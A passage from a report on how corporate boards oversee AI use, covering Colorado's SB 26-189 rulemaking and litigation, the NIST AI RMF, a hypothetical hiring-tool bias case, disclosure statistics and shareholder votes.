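The change of approach matters more to a board than the shorter list of duties. Under the 2024 Act, a company could have broken the law by having no risk-management programme, and directors would have found it hard to blame junior staff for that. Most breaches of SB 26-189 are likely to be operational, such as a missing notice or a late explanation.

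### The unfinished rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before 1 January 2027. His office filed a draft on 11 August 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft set out when software "materially influences" a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review, according to Byte Back (2026). A revised version followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. No final rules are known as of early December.

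Business groups asked for more time at the hearing, as reported in Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules. Weiser's office had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The request for more time is reasonable, since companies may see the final text only days before they have to comply.

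The lawsuit may give them longer. The April order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. Lawyers disagree about when xAI must make that request. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a deadline of 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from the new law. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts the 28 days from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking. The second reading is more likely, because it matches the joint motion quoted by Proskauer, in which Weiser said he would not enforce either law until the rulemaking ended. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended in October, and no later ruling is known.

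SB 26-189 is set to become binding on 1 January, but nobody will be able to enforce it for some weeks or months. The pause restrains only the attorney general and does not postpone a company's duties under the law. A rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, and directors who knowingly left the company in breach because no regulator could act would risk a finding of bad faith.

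In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal consumer law may override even the narrower Colorado law, on the theory that liability for discrimination pushes developers to alter their models' outputs. Arnold & Porter still tells companies to prepare for January, which is sensible because the statement was only a proposal and a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

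### Other state laws

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan says they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only to technology that substantially replaces human judgment. They can go further than Colorado's by letting people opt out or appeal to a human. In Connecticut, a 2026 law prevents employers from using automation as a defence to a discrimination claim, but lets courts give credit for testing a system for bias. A company that did impact assessments for Colorado's repealed Act may therefore still find them useful elsewhere.

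The best-known state AI laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they do not concern most boards, including those of retailers or banks that only use such models. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also aimed at large frontier developers.

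### The argument from existing law

*No Loopholes for AI*, a March 2026 Forum post by Vieira and Kerr-Shaw based on a Skadden memorandum, offers boards an approach to AI that does not depend on any of these statutes. A company that uses AI for a task must still obey the laws that govern the task. Fair-lending law applies to a loan decision whether an officer or an algorithm makes it, employment law applies to hiring software, and securities law applies to financial reports that AI helped to write. The post also rejects the excuse that nobody knew what the system would do, and advises companies to build AI checks into their existing compliance processes before writing new AI policies.

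*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, supports most of this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that Workday's software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him pursue claims that the software had discriminatory effects. She held that existing law could make even a vendor like Workday liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the hiring decision. But she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so how a company breaks the rules does sometimes matter legally. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the software was biased.

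The post is less reliable on enforcement. It cites guidance on AI hiring tools from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, without mentioning that the agency had removed such guidance from its website in January 2025. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects alone. The statutes have not changed, but private plaintiffs like Mobley and states are now the most likely to invoke them.

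False claims about AI are an easier test of existing law. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over misleading statements about their use of AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000. The SEC needed no AI statute because the rules against misleading clients already applied. The fault lay in what people at the two firms had said, so the cases show little about the harder problem of a system that does harm in ways its owner cannot explain.

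Vieira and Kerr-Shaw also warn directors that poor AI governance could breach their duty of care, but a shareholder suing over failed oversight would still have to prove bad faith.

The argument does not address a large gap in existing law, which mostly offers a remedy only after someone has been harmed and has found out why. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. The notices and explanations that companies would send under SB 26-189 would supply that information, and could make older discrimination laws easier to use against those companies.

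## From the NIST framework to board procedures

A statute can require a company to supervise its hiring software without explaining how the board would find out about the software. Advisers to American boards often address this with the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST issued in January 2023 for voluntary use.

### The four functions and the meaning of "govern"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers the whole organisation, including its policies, division of responsibility and attitude to risk. The other three apply to particular systems. A company maps a system by working out what it is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It measures the risks through tests and continued monitoring, and manages them by deciding which to address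 first and then addressing them.

Holly Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, set out the "govern" function in a 2023 Forum post. The function has six intended outcomes. A company that achieves them has working policies on AI risk, and the people who carry out those policies have the training and authority to do so. Its teams talk about AI risk, and it consults the people and organisations involved with its systems. It has procedures for risks from suppliers' software and data, and it prioritises workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when it manages AI risk.

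Most of this is work for managers. NIST wants companies to define roles, including the board's, but the six outcomes do not specify which decisions belong to directors or how often they should discuss AI. Gregory provides some of this detail, recommending that a board set clear reporting lines, agree on how to measure whether AI is working, and get regular updates. The board should also check that legal, human resources and IT staff all contribute to the system that management has built.

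Lawyers had practical reasons to adopt a voluntary framework. When Gregory wrote, the United States had no comprehensive AI statute to cite. The framework suits companies of any size in any sector, and NIST developed it with industry, so clients had little reason to resist it. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* reports that a banking trade group endorsed it in April 2024. In May 2024, Colorado's first AI Act offered a defence to companies that followed the framework, but that defence ended with the Act.

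A common reference can also become a standard, because a plaintiff or regulator may ask why one company ignored what its competitors followed. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that a related NIST draft could become a "de facto benchmark". Banks are closest to having such a standard. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. OCC (2026) covers many of the same topics as NIST, including risk classification, accountability, vendors, testing and reporting. Examiners are likely to question a bank that treats these steps as optional.

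Version 1.0 of the AI RMF was still current in August 2026, but NIST was revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST will therefore probably delete or reword one of the six "govern" outcomes. The other five do not depend on those subjects, so a company that already follows them should have little to redo. NIST has also renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, and several agencies now write "SI" for AI, but at the end of September the page still listed the framework under its old name. A company that cites the framework in a policy or contract should give the version number.

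### Where the Forum's advisers agree and differ

Three later Forum posts propose procedures for boards. Giunta and Suvanto published their five-item checklist in September 2024. *Strategic Governance of AI* (Bujno, Davine and Abrash, April 2025) presents a "roadmap" of about 40 questions from the consultancy Deloitte. *Do Boards Need AI Experts?* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, April 2026), a post from the law firm Debevoise, covers expertise. All three posts leave daily control of AI to managers and call for regular reports and for directors who understand the basics.

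The Forum posts offer little firm guidance on committees. Giunta and Suvanto suggest an AI ethics committee but do not say whether directors or managers would sit on it. Bujno and colleagues list the full board, an existing committee, a new one or a subcommittee, and think that existing committees may suit a company that makes limited use of AI. Gesser and colleagues mention the audit or risk committee, or a dedicated technology committee. EY (2025) found that 44% of the Fortune 100 companies that disclosed committee oversight of AI gave it to the audit committee. Other committees were more likely than audit committees to have the responsibility written into their charters, which suggests that some audit committees have taken it on informally.

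The sharpest difference concerns AI expertise on the board. Bujno and colleagues treat a director with AI experience as one option, alongside regular training and an outside advisory council. Gesser and colleagues see several drawbacks. Few AI experts are qualified to be directors of a public company, and few companies depend on AI enough to need one. An expert may have investments in AI companies or ties to vendors. The other directors may also defer to the expert and stop asking questions. This seems the most serious drawback because each director has a duty of oversight. Gesser and colleagues would still welcome a good candidate. Many boards are looking for one, and *Recent Developments for Directors*, another Forum post, describes targeted recruitment.

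A board can take advice instead of appointing an expert. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. Gesser and colleagues describe this as a defence in duty-of-care cases, whereas an oversight claim alleges bad faith. Relying on a competent adviser would also help to rebut that allegation, but only if the board had asked for the advice.

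Bujno and colleagues go further on reporting than Giunta and Suvanto. They ask which events should trigger a report between meetings, who presents it and what it contains. This is the most useful of their questions, because without set triggers managers decide what the board hears. None of the three posts suggests a threshold.

### A hiring tool in Germany and Colorado

A hypothetical Delaware company makes industrial pumps and has factories in Germany and Colorado. It buys software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview those with the highest scores. The company is a deployer in both places. The table marks what each AI law requires of the company and what is only advice.

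| Step | Germany (EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | Colorado (SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| List the tool in an inventory | Advised | Advised |
| Classify its risk | Advised, though the company's duties depend on the answer | Advised, though the company's duties depend on the answer |
| Tell applicants about it | Required | Required |
| Put people in charge of it | Required: trained overseers with authority | Required after a rejection, if commercially reasonable: a reviewer who can overturn it |
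| Test it for bias | Advised; the company must check the input data it controls | Advised |
| Escalate incidents | Required: stop using a dangerous system, and tell the provider and the regulator | Advised |
| Report to the board | Advised | Advised |

The human resources department bought the tool, so the IT department's software list may not include it. The inventory entry includes the vendor, the purpose, the countries and the people affected. It also includes the date the vendor first sold the system in the EU, which determines whether the exemption for older systems applies.

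The EU classifies recruitment as a high-risk use. In Colorado, the company must ask whether the score materially influences who gets the job, and a score that decides who gets an interview almost certainly does. If the tool also read emotions from video interviews, it might fall under an EU ban that already applies. For a pump maker's board, the tool is legally sensitive but not mission-critical. Gregory points out that EU data-protection law can also restrict profiling and automated decisions about staff, and a German works council, the employees' elected body, may have a say in how the company selects people.

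**Named owner.** The company makes its head of recruitment answerable for the tool. Neither law requires a single owner, which is a separate role from the people who can overrule the software. The head of recruitment needs to fill vacancies, so a compliance officer should also check the test results.

**Testing.** Suppose that in the first quarter of 2027 the tool passes 80 of 200 men (40%) and 50 of 200 women (25%). Women then pass at 62.5% of the men's rate. American employers have long used a four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The owner has to find out whether a genuine requirement of the job explains the gap, since the ratio alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. The vendor's own tests are not enough, because this company's applicants may differ from the people in the vendor's data. If the company also hired in New York City, a local law that Gregory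 describes would forbid it to use the tool without a bias audit in the previous year.

**Incident escalation.** The owner discovers that the gap appeared after the vendor updated the software in February. The company's rule requires any ratio below 80% to be reported to the compliance officer the same day and to the chair of the audit committee within three days. The owner suspends the tool. In early 2027 the EU Act would not yet require the company to tell a regulator, but after December it probably would if the company had reason to think that the tool endangered applicants' rights. The contract should also require the vendor to announce updates and help investigate them, because the law leaves much of this unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still leaves the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users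 to future work.

**Board report.** One page is enough. In it, management might tell the audit committee that the company uses one high-risk tool, which scored 400 applicants in the quarter, and that women passed at 62.5% of the men's rate after an update. The tool's owner has suspended it, and the vendor must explain the change by 30 April. Eleven rejected applicants in Colorado asked for human review, and the reviewers changed two decisions. Management ends the page by asking the committee to decide whether to look for another vendor. No AI statute requires such a page, but similar records helped Boeing's directors in court.

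### What companies disclose

The available figures come from different samples and use different definitions. ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, studied the proxy statements that S&P 500 companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, and *AI in Focus in 2025* (Mishra, 2025) presents the results. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) covers the S&P 100 for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. *Mind the Governance Gap* (ISS, 2026) covers a much wider range of companies.

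| Source | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | S&P 500, 2024 | Oversight by the board or a committee, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board | 31% |
| Mishra | S&P 500, 2024 | Explicit oversight by the board or a committee | 11% or just under 14% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | Oversight by the board or a committee | 54% |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | An AI policy, or a clear description of one | 45% |
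| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | Both oversight and a policy | 28% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Board-level oversight | 8% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | An AI policy | 9% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | At least one director with AI skills | 16% |

Company size explains much of the gap between 54% and 8%, since the S&P 100 contains only very large companies. The 31% figure is high because it includes any company with a director who had once worked in a "relevant industry", even if the board had never discussed AI. Mishra's post gives two different figures for explicit oversight and does not reconcile them. Disclosure is still growing. Mishra's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* reports an earlier ISS-Corporate count in which about 15% of the S&P 500 disclosed some oversight. Wenger's figures imply that 29% of the largest companies disclosed neither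 oversight nor a policy.

The National Association of Corporate Directors asked about AI in its 2025 survey of board practices. *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, an unsigned web page, reports that 27% of boards have AI governance in their committee charters, but it gives no sample size, so the figure deserves little weight. It is consistent with WilmerHale's *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites surveys showing that only a minority of boards have a formal framework or clear measures.

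### How shareholders vote on AI

Shareholders can ask for more by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Proposals on AI usually call for a report on its risks, an outside assessment or a board committee. Those that reached a vote in 2024 won 20% support on average, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025). None passed, though one at Netflix reached 43% and one at Apple 37.5%.

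Support for AI proposals has since fallen. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) counts 18 filed at major companies by 30 June 2026. Thirteen reached the ballot and received average support of 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. At the Canadian company Shopify, shareholders rejected a proposal on responsible AI that the board called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

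These votes are weak evidence that investors are content. Shareholders now approve few proposals of any kind. In the year to June 2026, 13 of 334 passed, and McCarthy, Sasso and Chapman show in *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* that all 13 concerned governance matters such as how shareholders elect directors. Founders' shares can also carry extra votes, and Wenger notes that at Meta these votes hid strong support from outside shareholders for several AI proposals. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI. An investor can hold that view and still reject a proposal that seems badly drafted or too prescriptive.

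Shareholders may soon lose this route. On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that requires companies to put qualifying proposals on the ballot, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents.

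### Whether oversight works

A proxy statement can show that a committee has AI in its charter, but it rarely shows what the committee read, what it asked or whether managers changed anything as a result. Mishra reports the worry that voluntary disclosure amounts to "window dressing". The counts can also understate oversight, since a board may supervise AI carefully and publish nothing about it.

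Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies with and without board oversight to see which had fewer discriminatory tools, breaches or costly failures. None of the counts above measures these outcomes. ISS finds that, in the five sectors with the most AI governance, companies with AI-skilled directors are also more likely to have AI policies, but this only links one formal measure to another. Wenger suggests that the lack of AI proposals at Lockheed Martin, which disclosed more than Meta or Citigroup, may show that its approach works, but it may show only that the company keeps its investors informed. Boeing shows that formal oversight can fall short, because its board's reporting system satisfied a court but did not prevent the blowout.

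Some scholars doubt that boards could protect the public even if they did all this well. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even structures designed to put safety first have trouble withstanding the profit motive. His main example was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has long made a related argument from corporate law, that workers and consumers need outside regulation because only shareholders elect directors and can sue in the company's name.

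A woman whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects has no vote at the pump company. Its directors have a legal duty to pay attention to her treatment mainly because discrimination law makes wrongly rejecting her a risk for the company. When Colorado dropped compulsory impact assessments, boards no longer had to make sure managers did them.

The best reply is that regulation depends on internal governance. A regulator cannot watch every recruiter's screen, and the EU Act relies on companies to keep logs, train overseers and report incidents. Companies can also adopt internal procedures before a law takes effect, which matters when legislators keep changing the dates. This is a good argument for having both regulation and internal governance, but much of the objection still holds. If bias testing is expensive and no law requires it, a board can decide in good faith to stop paying for it, and rejected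 applicants cannot challenge that decision under Delaware's duty of oversight.
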